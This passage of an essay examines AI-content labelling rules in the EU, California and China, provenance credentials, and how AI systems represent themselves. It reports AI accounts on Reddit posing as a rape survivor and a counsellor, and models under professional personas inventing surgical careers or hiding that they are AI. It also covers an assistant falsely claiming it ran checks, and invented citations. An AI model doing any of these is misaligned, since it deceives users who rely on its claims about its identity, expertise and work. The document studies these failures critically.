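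### Describing a picture or warning about it

A *process-based* label describes how a picture was made, while a *harm-based* label warns that it may mislead. In *Unspectacular Feed*, LeeYouk (2026) takes this distinction from Wittenberg and colleagues. Suppose a river floods a town overnight. One news site publishes a generated picture of a flooded street that matches every eyewitness report. Another publishes a real photograph of the same street in a 2019 flood, captioned "This morning."

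| | Generated picture of this morning's flood | Real photograph of the 2019 flood, captioned "This morning" |
|---|---|---|
| Process-based label | "Made with AI" | None |
| Harm-based label about false claims | None | "This photograph shows an earlier flood" |

A platform that labels only AI content will flag an accurate AI-generated picture but not a misleading photograph. If it instead warns only about false claims, it will flag the misleading photograph but leave the generated picture unlabeled, and users will take that picture for a photograph.

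Warnings are harder to administer because someone has to decide what is true. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) cites a study of COVID-19 warning labels on TikTok. Of the videos examined, 37.3% carried a warning although their information was harmless, and 7.7% contained harmful or misleading information without a warning.

Giving officials the power to decide what is true is also legally risky. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) examines 409 laws and policies on false and harmful information online, and reports that courts in India and Mongolia struck down such measures. Since 2023, new rules have increasingly dealt with platforms, remedies for victims and provenance. Regulators can usually establish how someone made a picture without taking sides on what it shows, but that doesn't help with the 2019 photograph.

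### "Authentic or truthful"

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required the disclosure of deepfakes since 2 August 2026. The Act defines a deepfake as an AI-generated or AI-altered picture, recording or video that resembles something that exists, such as a person, place or event, and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful."

Whether this definition covers an accurate fake depends on how we read "or." In the strict logical sense, the flood picture is "authentic or truthful" because it is truthful, so it doesn't *falsely* appear to be. On that reading, a deepfake has to be both inauthentic and untrue, and the news site has nothing to disclose. On a broader reading, content is a deepfake if it falsely appears authentic or if it falsely appears truthful.

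The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) support the broader reading. They define authenticity as whether content is what it purports to be "in terms of its source or creation process," and truthfulness as whether it is factually correct. They describe content that fails the test as "non-authentic or untruthful," so either failure is enough. Their examples of deepfakes include cloned voices of a newspaper podcast's presenters discussing the news, and a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees on the past year's results. The Commission doesn't assume that the news or the results are false.

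The definition therefore covers an accurate AI-generated picture of a real flood if viewers would take it for a photograph. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle how to read the definition. But a narrow reading that covered only false content would exempt a voice clone whenever it read out a true sentence, which would defeat the Act's aim of reducing impersonation.

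The Commission also says that content can be a deepfake even if nobody intended to deceive. If deployers can foresee that children or people who know little about AI will see a picture, it may count as a deepfake if it would fool those viewers, even if it wouldn't fool an average viewer.

### Duties and exceptions in the EU

The Act gives different duties to providers and deployers. *Providers*, such as the company behind an image generator, must add machine-readable marks to their output and make a way of detecting the marks available. *Deployers*, who use AI systems professionally, must disclose deepfakes in a way viewers can notice without special tools. They must also label AI-generated text they publish to inform people about matters of public interest.

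There are several exceptions.

- People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes don't have to label what they make.
- Providers don't have to mark standard edits, such as minor cropping or colour correction, and insignificant changes don't turn a photograph into a deepfake.
- Makers of evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works must still disclose deepfakes, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work.
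- Publishers don't have to label text if a person has reviewed its substance and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.
- The duties don't apply where the law authorises the use of AI to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes.

The exception for text fits the assurance account of testimony. An editor who has checked an article can answer for its claims, so readers lose little if a machine drafted it. The Act rightly has no such exception for deepfakes. An editor can vouch that a street flooded, but that doesn't give a generated picture of the flood the details a camera would have recorded.

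The exception for standard edits is too generous in places. The Commission's list includes sharpening, filling in pixels "for enhanced clarity" and colouring black-and-white pictures. Each of these can add details the camera never captured. If a program fills in the letters on a blurred number plate or colours a soldier's grey scarf red, viewers may mistake a guess for what the camera recorded. The Commission limits the exception to edits that don't change the meaning of the content, so a regulator could still object to the number plate. The scarf would probably pass, although a historian trying to identify the soldier's regiment might rely on its colour.

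Documentaries get less freedom than films that are plainly fiction. When a work is both informative and creative, the Commission says its informative character should prevail and the ordinary labelling duty applies. If Morgan Neville generated new lines in Anthony Bourdain's voice for a film released in Europe today, he would probably have to disclose this to viewers by the time they first heard the lines. The duty doesn't apply to *Roadrunner* itself, because it excludes deepfakes made before 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the market by that date had until 2 December to start marking their output. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for a company, 3% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher, though smaller companies face the lower of the two.

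To help companies comply, the Commission published a code of practice on 10 June 2026. Munch (2026) reports in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that independent experts drew it up. The code is voluntary, but the law firm Reed Smith explains that the Commission and the AI Board have formally accepted it as a way to demonstrate compliance. The second draft, which Sekwenz analysed, required providers to combine digitally signed metadata with a watermark that people can't perceive.

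The EU has also designed official icons for fully generated content and partly modified content, along with a basic AI marker to which publishers can add text, according to eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels*. The text matters for true content because the icons alone don't distinguish a careful reconstruction of a real flood from a picture of a flood that never happened.

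### California and China

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, list the EU, China and California as major jurisdictions that legally require marking or disclosure. California's AI Transparency Act, which legislators amended in 2025, applies mainly to companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users. Since August 2026 these companies have had to put a hidden disclosure in generated images, video and audio, offer users a visible one, and provide a free detection tool. The hidden disclosure identifies the company, the system and the time of creation. From January 2027 large platforms will have to look for this data and show it to users, and from 2028 new cameras and recorders will have to offer a similar record.

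China's labelling measures, which took effect in September 2025, go further. Providers must add hidden marks to generated content, and a visible or audible label where the content could confuse the public. Platforms must check for the hidden marks. They label a post as generated if they find one, as possibly generated if only the user has declared it, and as suspected of being generated if they only detect traces of AI.

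| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must generated text carry hidden marks? | Yes, with exceptions | No | Yes |
| Who is responsible for visible labels? | Professional users | Users, if they choose to add one | Providers, platforms and the people who post |
| Must private individuals disclose? | No | No | Yes, when they post generated content |

None of the three laws exempts a publisher because the content is true. They differ most in how they treat someone who posts a generated picture of a real flood on her own account. China requires her to declare that the picture is generated, but Europe and California don't, so her followers there depend on the hidden mark and on whether the platform reads it.

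Platforms often don't label synthetic media. On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded 17 images and videos from ten AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. All but two of the files contained detectable marks. A day later the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%), ranging from 14 of 17 on Instagram to 7 of 17 on X. When the researchers downloaded the files again, most of the original marks were gone. In a separate sample of users' posts on subjects such as war and elections, platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified.

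### What a content credential proves

The AI Act doesn't name a technique for marking content, but according to *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026), in practice it points towards the C2PA standard and a draft international standard. C2PA stands for the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology and media companies. Its *content credentials* are signed records that travel with a file. For a photograph of the flood, they would work roughly like this.

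1. The photographer's camera writes a record of the time, the device and the fact that a camera captured the image.
2. The camera calculates a *hash* of the picture and adds it to the record. A hash is a short string of characters that will almost certainly come out differently if anyone alters even one pixel.
3. The camera signs the record with a secret key, and a certificate shows whose key it is.
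4. An editor crops and brightens the picture. His software writes a second record, which lists these changes, refers back to the first record and contains a hash of the new version. The software then signs it.
5. A reader's app checks that the signatures are valid, that they come from signers it trusts, and that the hash matches the picture on the screen.

If someone later paints out a car using software that doesn't write records, the hash won't match and the check will fail. But anyone can take a screenshot, which doesn't copy the record. A watermark in the image itself may survive a screenshot, although further editing can damage it. A picture without a credential may therefore be genuine or fake, and most genuine photographs still don't have one.

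*Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) describes provenance systems as answering "where did this come from?" rather than "does it look fake?" Whether the picture's message is true is a third question. The 2019 photograph could have a valid credential despite its false caption, because the caption isn't part of the signed record. The date in the record would show that the caption is false, but only to readers who checked it. Someone could also point a signing camera at a screen showing a generated flood, and the record would correctly state that a camera had captured the image. The accurate generated picture could also have a valid credential, stating that an AI model made it.

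A credential gives readers someone to hold responsible. If a newspaper signs a picture, it can't easily deny having published it, and a forger can't sign in the newspaper's name without its key. But the statements in the signed record are still only as reliable as the people and devices that wrote them.

### Fisher's argument for labels

In *Something AI Should Tell You*, Fisher makes the philosophical case for labelling generated content on public platforms. She offers several arguments, some of which are about knowledge, and thinks they are sufficient when taken together. Generated content is more likely to be inaccurate, because nothing in the process ties it to reality. When it is inaccurate, it is more convincing, because people are used to trusting anything that looks like a photograph. It also goes wrong in unfamiliar ways. For example, a language model may invent a plausible reference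 without any of the motives that help us spot a human bullshitter.

Her other arguments concern expression. People value a novel or painting partly as the work of a mind, and they would think less of *Guernica* if a machine had produced it. They also give weight to a political opinion because somebody holds it, and a bot has no vote. She also worries that unlabelled machine text could erode the expectation of sincerity that makes assertion possible, though she admits this is speculative.

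Inaccuracy is a weak reason to label true content. Fisher acknowledges the objection that people can use generators to portray real events accurately, but she suspects they will mostly use them to portray things that never happened. Her suspicion may justify a general labelling policy, but it gives a publisher who has carefully checked a generated picture of a flood no reason to think that picture needs a label.

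Fisher could give a better reason for disclosure. She notes that a photograph gives perceptual evidence, whereas a drawing is more like testimony about what happened. Viewers who mistake a generated picture for a photograph therefore mistake one kind of evidence for another, even if every detail is right. Her arguments about expression don't depend on accuracy either. If a bot posts a sound case for changing the voting system, readers are still wrong to count it as one more citizen's opinion.

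Fisher also limits the duty sensibly. In principle, concern for knowledge is a reason to label only what a reasonable audience could take for reality. A lettuce with the face of Liz Truss, the former British prime minister, needs no label, but a picture of Truss in a lettuce costume might. Fisher also sees no reason to label chatbot text that people paste into a post and adopt as their own, since it has become their expression. That seems right for an opinion, because they can now answer for it, but wrong for an account of how they escaped a flood if the chatbot made up what they saw.

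### What labels do to belief

Fisher hopes labels will help viewers direct their scepticism where it belongs, and says researchers will have to test this. The results so far are mixed. Wittenberg and colleagues showed misleading AI-generated images to 7,579 Americans in two experiments. Process-based labels, which only mentioned AI, and harm-based warnings both reduced belief in the posts' claims. But LeeYouk reports that the process-based labels had little effect on whether people intended to engage with a post, so the warnings were better suited to discouraging people from sharing misinformation.

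Because those images were all misleading, the experiments couldn't show how labels affect belief in true claims. Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested this in a survey of more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU, who judged true and false claims illustrated with human-made or generated images. Labels on the generated images made people less likely to believe the false claims, as intended, but also the true ones. Altay and Gilardi found a similar effect for text in experiments with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Labeling a headline as AI-generated lowered its perceived accuracy even when it was true, though by only about a third as much as labeling it false. Readers seemed to assume that a machine had written the whole article.

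It is reasonable for readers to believe a claim somewhat less when a label tells them that its picture is AI-generated. Suppose a reader who sees only the caption is 60% sure that the street flooded, and would be 85% sure if she also saw what she took to be a photograph. If a label tells her that the picture is generated, she loses the photographic evidence and should go back to about 60%. She makes a mistake only if she drops well below that, say to 40%, without any reason to think that sites using AI pictures write less reliable captions. A labelled picture should therefore be compared with the same claim with no picture, not with the same claim and a picture that passes for a photograph. When a publisher complains that a label makes readers doubt a true story, those readers may have lost only the confidence they would have gained by mistaking the picture for a photograph.

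Labels can also affect how people judge unlabeled content. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' survey, people were more inclined to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images when other images had labels. On a platform that labels AI content, the lack of a label on the 2019 photograph may therefore make its caption seem more credible.

Incomplete labelling can lead users to trust unlabelled fakes too much. Suppose 25 of every 100 realistic posts on a platform are generated, and the platform labels a third of those. About 17 of the roughly 92 unlabelled posts are then generated, so a user who sees no label should think there is an 18% chance that the post is generated. If she believes that the platform labels 95% of generated posts, she will put the chance below 2%.

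A warning does not always remove the influence of a fake. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), who showed people deepfake videos of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many of those who believed a warning that the video was fake still let the confession influence their judgement of the person. A label on an accurate re-creation could fail in the same way. Viewers might remember that it was generated and still believe its invented details, such as a dog on a roof, so the label should identify them.

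Disclosure can also harm honest publishers. LeeYouk describes 13 experiments in which Schilke and Reimann found that people had less trust in those who disclosed using AI, whether or not disclosure was compulsory. A magazine producer whom LeeYouk interviewed had used AI to extend images to fit a page but hadn't disclosed it, partly for fear that viewers would assume the whole post was generated. More specific labels might reduce this fear. LeeYouk's own system lets creators mark the altered parts of an image and explain why they altered them. In a small trial with 15 creators and 15 viewers, creators said the system helped them describe their choices precisely, but viewers who approved of a disclosure didn't always trust what the picture showed.

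### A rule against false modality

These results favour labels that describe what a thing is over a bare "AI" badge. Publishers, and AI systems that help them, could follow this short rule.

No one should present a picture, recording or video as a more direct record of an event than it is. If a substantial number of people would otherwise mistake it for a more direct record and might rely on it, whoever presents it should tell them, where they see or hear it, what kind of thing it is and which parts did not come from the event. This applies even when the content is accurate. Disclosure is not required for changes that don't affect what people would use the record to find out, or for a pretence that the audience already understands.

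The rule follows the four-part test from the Rapid Shave case, but applies it to modality. It doesn't mention AI, because a skilled retoucher can mislead viewers in the same way as an image generator. It also covers the 2019 photograph, which isn't a record of this morning's flood.

A broadcaster might use AI to dub a minister's Polish speech into English in her own voice, with matching lip movements. If the translation is accurate, viewers will be right about what she said. But they may also believe that she speaks fluent English and chose the English words herself, and they may judge her sincerity from a tone that the model produced. The rule requires a note such as "Translated from Polish. AI-generated voice and lip movements." An ordinary dub by an actor needs no note, because viewers can tell the voice isn't hers. The EU's rules give much the same result. They exempt AI translations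 of text from marking, but not realistic speech in a particular person's voice, and the English version would count as a deepfake if viewers took it for the original.

A colour-corrected news photograph usually needs no disclosure. If the camera's settings have turned brown floodwater blue, an editor can restore the brown without telling anyone, because the correction makes the picture more accurate. But if she darkens a pale sky until the storm looks far worse than it was, she has changed something readers would use to judge the storm. A label would be an odd remedy, because she could publish the accurate version instead. The photograph's purpose also matters. Scientists studying pollution might use the exact colour of the water as evidence, so they would need to know about even a small correction.

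The generated picture of the real flood needs a label, however well it matches the reports. A label such as "AI illustration based on eyewitness accounts. The people shown are invented" would be enough, provided it stays with the picture when others share it. Readers could still learn roughly how high the water came, but they would know not to rely on the picture for details such as whether a neighbour's door was open. A simple map or cartoon of the flood would not need this label, because nobody would mistake it for a photograph.

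The rule also applies to the resident who posts the picture on her own account, although European law exempts her. She doesn't need a lawyer or an editor to type "not a real photo." A chatbot can make the picture and write a caption if she asks, but it shouldn't write "Taken from my window this morning."

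## What an AI system says about who or what is speaking

A chatbot that captions a generated picture "Taken from my window this morning" misrepresents itself as well as the picture. Chatbots can make false claims about themselves in any conversation, and users usually can't check them. A chatbot might claim to be human, to have lived through something, to hold a professional licence, or to be a different model from the one that is running. The advice that accompanies such a claim can still be true.

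| False claim | True advice | What the user still gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm Daniel, a real person on the support team." | She can cancel her contract free of charge until the end of the month | She thinks an employee has looked at her account and will stand by what he told her |
| "When I gave up smoking, the first three days were the worst." | Withdrawal is usually worst in the first few days | She thinks she is talking to someone who managed it |
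| "I'm a registered pharmacist." | Grapefruit juice can be dangerous with simvastatin, a cholesterol drug | She thinks a trained person who could lose her licence has considered her case |
| "I run on the newest and largest model." | A spreadsheet formula that works | She trusts the next answer too much, and may be wrong about which company handles her data |

The invented pharmacist is the most dangerous of these. A real pharmacist would ask what else the patient takes. If the patient assumes the invented one has considered everything, she may not mention her other medicines, and the warning about grapefruit, though correct, will have made her less careful.

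The invented ex-smoker's story misleads the smoker even though its fact about withdrawal is true and appears in any leaflet, because she also takes the story as evidence that people like her succeed. If a model tells the same story to 10,000 smokers, each of them will wrongly think she has met someone who gave up. This is the same problem as the five helmet reviews by one author, on a larger scale.

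Users can also be wrong about which model they are using when nobody has lied to them. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, ChatGPT switches some paying users to a smaller model when they reach a usage limit, and when the company retired its GPT-5.1 models in March 2026, existing conversations continued on newer models. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT would keep telling users which model was active if they asked. A true answer helps them decide how far to trust its other answers.

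### The counterpart and its capacities

Simon (2025), in *Generative AI, Quadruple Deception & Trust*, distinguishes four kinds of deception. The first two are deception about whom one is talking to and about what AI can do. A customer is deceived in the first way if she takes a chatbot for a human agent, and in the second if she knows it is a program but thinks it feels sorry for her. The first often leads to the second, because someone who takes a chatbot for a human will naturally assume it has human understanding.

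Telling users that they are talking to an AI corrects any belief that it is human, but they may still attribute human qualities to it. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum found that people attributed empathy to ELIZA, his simple conversation program, even when they knew it was a program. Natale (2024), in *Digital media and the banalization of deception*, mentions similar research on Replika, a companion chatbot whose users can become strongly attached to it while knowing that it is software. Natale uses the term "banal deception" for design features, such as the gendered voices of Siri and Alexa, that shape people's responses without passing a machine off as human.

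The term is rather broad, since Natale also applies it to cinema, where still images seem to move although the audience knows how films work. An audience with no false belief isn't deceived under the definitions discussed earlier. A warm voice that makes a caller more patient has influenced her, but it deceives her only if she concludes that something on the line cares about her.

That conclusion can matter even when the advice is good, as in therapy. Suppose a chatbot teaches an anxious man a breathing exercise, and it works. He may still believe that his therapist is concerned about him and would notice if he stopped coming. On the Blog of the APA, Simon argues that most kinds of therapy depend on this relationship, though she grants that a strict behaviourist might accept a chatbot as a full substitute. The behaviourist's patient would also benefit from the exercise but, unlike the anxious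 man, would not have lost a relationship he thought he had.

Rules about capacities are difficult because people dispute which capacities AI systems have. Simon considers it obvious that current systems only simulate empathy and consciousness. In its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI tells them not to claim confidently that they are or aren't conscious. An honesty rule doesn't have to settle this dispute to forbid a language model from saying it has given up smoking, since that is false whatever the model understands or feels.

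### The experiment on ChangeMyView

Someone might defend an invented personal history by saying that it gets people to listen to a good argument. An experiment on Reddit seemed to show how well AI accounts could persuade people this way. Members of the forum ChangeMyView post opinions and invite others to argue them out of them. In April 2025, the forum's moderators told members that University of Zurich researchers had experimented on them without their knowledge. Over about four months, the researchers' AI accounts had posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that a model wrote them. One account posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement.

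The researchers compared three kinds of comment. For the first, the model received only the member's post. For the second, it also received another model's guesses about the member's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, based on earlier posts. For the third, they used a model trained on comments that had already changed people's minds in the forum. The researchers measured success by counting "deltas", which members award to comments that change their view. In their draft paper, they reported that the first two kinds earned deltas about 17% and 18% of the time and the third about 9%, compared with roughly 3% for human commenters.

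The moderators objected that nobody had consented and that the forum's rules required people to disclose AI-generated comments. The researchers replied that asking for consent would have ruined the experiment, and that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief lawyer called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level." The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish the results.

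These results can't show that the invented histories made the comments persuasive, because the researchers varied what information the model was given about the member, not whether its comments included an invented history or disclosed that an AI wrote them. The comparison with humans is also inexact, because human commenters chose which posts to answer and how much effort to make.

Later experiments directly tested whether the stated source affects persuasion. Boissin and colleagues (2025) had 955 people discuss a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with a language model that argued against it. They told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that it was a human expert. The conversations reduced belief in both groups, with no significant difference between them. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public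 policies, which were labelled as written by an AI, labelled as written by a human expert, or unlabelled. The arguments moved opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference.

An "AI-generated" label may affect headlines differently from arguments, since the experiments described in the last section found that it reduced belief even in true headlines. This is probably because readers can assess an argument for themselves but have little besides the source to judge a headline by.

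The persuasion experiments therefore weaken the claim that a good argument must seem to come from a person, but they don't refute it. Their participants had agreed to read or talk, while forum members can scroll past any comment marked as AI. A human expert is also a different kind of source from a rape survivor. When a survivor describes how people treated him afterwards, his experience is most of the argument, and an AI that tells the same story has no such experience.

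The defence also faces a dilemma, because the AI loses nothing by dropping the invented history unless it affects what readers believe, and in that case they are relying on something false. A defender could reply that some readers reject good arguments from an AI out of prejudice. But Chief Justice Warren's answer to the seller of reprocessed goods applies here too. Even if an audience has poor reasons for caring about a source, that doesn't entitle anyone to lie about it.

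### A bot named Fred

AI companies publish rules on how their models should describe themselves. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, which Nejati-Mehr and colleagues quote, calls honesty "a core aspect of our vision for Claude's ethical character." How such an aim works in practice depends on what happens when a business gives the model a persona, and OpenAI's Model Spec includes a sample conversation about this situation.

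Under the October 2025 edition, the assistant by default "should not mislead the user, developer, or third parties," whether by stating falsehoods or by withholding information that would "materially change the user's understanding of the truth." It should also be forthright about its knowledge, capabilities and actions. It may answer a pleasantry such as "How are you?" naturally if there is no likelihood that the user will think it is human.

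Pretence is also acceptable when the user has asked for it. In one example, a user wants made-up government statistics for a satirical article, and OpenAI comments that "it's not lying if the user doesn't have a reasonable expectation of truth." The same reasoning covers a user who asks the model to play a ship's doctor in a story. It doesn't cover a persona that a business has chosen, because the customer may not know about the pretence.

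A business can still override the default with an explicit instruction. In the sample conversation, a developer tells the model that it is Fred, a bot built on GPT-4, and that if anyone asks about this, it should say it doesn't know or "lightly deflect". When a user asks whether Fred runs on GPT-4, the answer OpenAI approves begins, "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred."

Fred admits to being a bot, so he doesn't deceive the user about talking to a machine. But he says he isn't sure which model he runs on, even though the developer has just told him. The developer's instruction allowed him to deflect, so he could have kept the company's secret without lying by saying "I can't discuss which model I run on."

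Nejati-Mehr and colleagues discuss a case similar to Fred's, in which an accountant promises her boss that she will lie to the auditors about the firm's books, and then does so. She keeps her word to her boss but deceives the auditors, so whether she acted honestly depends on which of them one is considering. Fred's obedience likewise gives the developer, but not the user, a reason to trust him.

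In reply, OpenAI warns developers that using a model's output to mislead people may break its usage policies. It points out that anyone can use ChatGPT directly and get a transparent service. It also expects developers who treat users badly to lose customers to competitors. But a customer who never learns that a support agent was a program, or which model was behind it, won't take her business elsewhere for that reason.

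OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that only explicit instructions can override truthfulness, because this keeps any change "transparent and legible." That makes sense when the user gives the instruction, since she knows what she asked for. When a developer gives it, the developer can see the change but the person it affects cannot.

The section on lying has no separate protection for someone who sincerely asks whether she is talking to an AI. If a developer explicitly told the model to say it was human, that section alone would not forbid it, although the usage policies or the law might. None of the section's examples involves a true answer with an invented history behind it, either. The wording on withholding information could cover an imaginary nurse, but only if "the truth" includes where the advice came from. In August 2026 OpenAI added a separate section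 on what a model can do, called "Be clear about capabilities and limits."

### What models say when they have a persona

A hint isn't supposed to be enough to override OpenAI's default. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, tested how models behave when their instructions give them a human career but nobody has told them to hide anything. The sixteen models, all with openly available weights, came from companies including Meta, Google and OpenAI. Diep asked each model four questions about its expertise, beginning with how it had acquired its knowledge. In some conversations the model had no persona or was given the persona of an AI assistant. In others it was given a human persona, such as a renowned neurosurgeon with 25 years of experience.

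The models acknowledged being AI in at least 99.8% of their answers without a professional persona, but in only 36.2% with one. The rate was 60.1% for a financial adviser, 34.3% for a small business owner, 26.5% for a classical musician and 24.0% for a neurosurgeon. On the first question, the neurosurgeon persona mentioned being an AI only 3.8% of the time. In one conversation the model described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations, while sounding properly cautious about the limits of its knowledge, which a careful user would have found reassuring.

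The models plainly could tell the truth about themselves, and a short addition to the neurosurgeon's instructions often got them to do it.

| Change to the neurosurgeon's instructions | Answers that acknowledged being AI |
|---|---|
| None | 22.7% |
| "You are roleplaying as" instead of "You are" | 12.4% |
| "Always prioritize honesty" | 26.2% |
| "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" | 66.6% |

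(The first figure differs slightly from 24.0% because Diep ran this as a separate experiment.) A general appeal to honesty had little effect, perhaps because the models didn't apply it to their own biographies. More worryingly, telling the models that the neurosurgeon was a role made them less likely to mention being AI. That instruction makes the pretence clear to the model but not to the user.

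Under the professional personas, the average rate at which models disclosed that they were AI ranged from 2.8% for one model to 74.2% for another, and model size explained very little of the difference. The effect of instructing a model to answer honestly about its nature also varied widely, from a fall in disclosure of 8 percentage points to a rise of 89.5.

Diep never asked the models "Are you an AI?", so a model that stayed in character hadn't necessarily denied being one. The experiment also used only one wording for each persona, and it measured what models wrote, not what users believed. But a model that invents a surgical career when asked "How did you acquire your knowledge?" has already made a false claim about its source, and a patient who believes that claim has no reason to ask a more direct question.

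In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), mainly from the UK's AI Security Institute, asked a range of models directly whether they were AI, in 7,000 text and 42,000 voice tests. Under ordinary instructions, the models often disclosed that they were. They disclosed it much less often when given a role such as "a female called Jane," and an instruction like "Do not say you are AI under any circumstance" could suppress disclosure almost completely. Rates also varied by developer and between text and speech.

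Gausen and colleagues want developers to build disclosure into the model itself, because a business can leave a label off its chat window and a phone call can't display one. Under their proposal, a model must always answer "Are you a human?" clearly, but needn't interrupt a story or a companion chat to remind users that it is an AI. They distinguish questions about identity from questions about role. If a user asks "Are you my girlfriend?" or "Are you a maths tutor?", the model may say yes, because an AI can play either role.

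This distinction is helpful, but the category of roles is too wide. An AI can be a maths tutor in every way that matters to a pupil who wants help with fractions. But it can't be a registered nurse, because a registered nurse has passed nursing examinations and answers to a regulator. Answering yes to "Are you a woman?" is harmless in a story but not on a dating site, where the person asking wants to know whom she might meet. A better test is whether the user is asking about the part the system is playing or about a fact she intends to rely on.

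### Disclosure laws and licences

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which also covers deepfakes, requires providers to design systems that interact with people so that those people are told they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person in the circumstances. The duty applies no matter how accurate the system's answers are. But it would not stop a chatbot that says "I'm an AI assistant" from also claiming that it spent ten years on a hospital ward, which a confused user might believe.

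California's BOT Act, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote, but only where the purpose is "knowingly deceiving the person about the content of the communication." A bot that poses as a human while telling the exact truth about a car therefore seems not to violate the Act. The legislature had in effect adopted the view that a false source matters only when it is used to deceive people about the content. Its 2025 law on companion chatbots has no such condition. That law requires a clear notice whenever a reasonable user would take the chatbot for a human, though it doesn't apply to bots that only provide customer service.

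Another California law, in force since January 2026, bars AI systems and their advertising from using terms that imply that a licensed health professional is giving the advice. As with the FTC's rule on invented customers, good advice is no defence. The chatbot in the table breaks this law when it calls itself a registered pharmacist, even though it is right about grapefruit. The law covers only the health professions, so inventing a financial adviser would be illegal only under some other rule.

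### A rule for what a system says about itself

A rule for AI systems could combine the best parts of these approaches.

An AI system should not claim or imply, to anyone who may rely on it, that it is human, has had experiences it has not had, holds a licence, or is a different model. It may use a name and manner that a business has chosen, and it may decline to say which model it runs on. If someone sincerely asks whether she is talking to an AI, it should say yes, whatever the business has told it. If she shows that she has taken it for a person, it should correct her without waiting to be asked. It may keep up a pretence that the user has set up until she steps outside it.

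Under this rule Fred can keep his name and his employer's secret, but he can't say that he isn't sure. The neurosurgeon can use a surgeon's vocabulary, but if a user asks where it learned all this, it has to say from training data, not in a residency. A user who is writing a novel can interview the same neurosurgeon about its first operation. If she then asks whether her own headaches need a scan, her question is no longer part of the fiction.

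The rule is hardest to apply when nobody asks whether they are talking to an AI. Suppose an airline's chat window connects customers to an AI system called "Emma," with no photograph or label. A customer asks whether she can get a refund for a cancelled flight, and Emma correctly says yes and explains how to claim it. The customer leaves believing that she spoke to a woman called Emma, and she would be mildly surprised to learn otherwise.

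Emma's silence is hard to condemn under the four-part test. The name gives customers who expect a human a false idea of who is speaking, and they haven't agreed to any pretence. But this customer relied on the airline's refund policy, not on Emma being a person. Human agents sometimes use false names too, and few customers would feel cheated to learn an agent's real name. The verdict would change if Emma had added that in six years she had never seen the airline refuse such a claim, because that would have given the customer a false reason for confidence.

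Even so, Emma should say at the start that she is an AI. Tarsney argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards against deception than people ordinarily do. One reason to agree is that Emma can't tell which customers are relying on her being human. One customer may be choosing words to spare an employee's feelings, and another may be describing a bereavement because she thinks a person is listening. Neither is likely to ask whether Emma is a machine, since the question would be rude if she were human.

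A football comparison by Nejati-Mehr and colleagues suggests when an AI system should identify itself. Professional players who own up to a referee's mistake win praise because nobody expects it of them, but friends playing in a park without a referee have to be honest about their own fouls. By the same reasoning, if the airline's chat window already says "AI assistant," Emma, the airline's AI, can go straight to the refund. If it doesn't, or if she can't tell, she has to disclose it herself. "I'm Emma, the airline's AI assistant" takes a second to read, and a customer who would rather talk to a person can ask for one.

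## What an AI system says about how it reached an answer

Emma can tell every customer that she is the airline's AI and still mislead one of them by saying she has just checked his booking when she hasn't. AI systems often make several such claims about how they reached a single answer. Suppose the treasurer of a choir registered as a charity uploads a list of donations totalling £5,000. She asks an AI assistant how much Gift Aid, a British tax refund for charities, the choir can claim. The assistant answers, "£1,250. The tax office's guidance sets the rate, I ran a script to confirm that every donor has signed a declaration, and I multiplied the total by a quarter." The amount is right, but the assistant didn't open the guidance or run a script, and it may not have multiplied the way it describes.

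The treasurer uses such claims to decide what she needn't check. If she believes that a script has gone through the declarations, she won't go through them herself. This year all the declarations are there, but if one is missing next year and the assistant says the same thing, the choir will claim money it isn't owed.

### References that don't exist or don't help

A citation can mislead in three ways even when the statement beside it is correct. The reference may not exist, it may exist but not support the statement, or it may support the statement but the system found it only after settling on the answer.

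Invented references are the easiest to count. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an early study in which Walters and Wilder asked two OpenAI models for short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 had made up 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. According to *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a 2026 benchmark of 13 models still found rates between 14% and 95%. That paper also separates invented papers from real ones cited with a wrong author or year. A wrong author or year is usually less serious, because a reader can often still find the paper.

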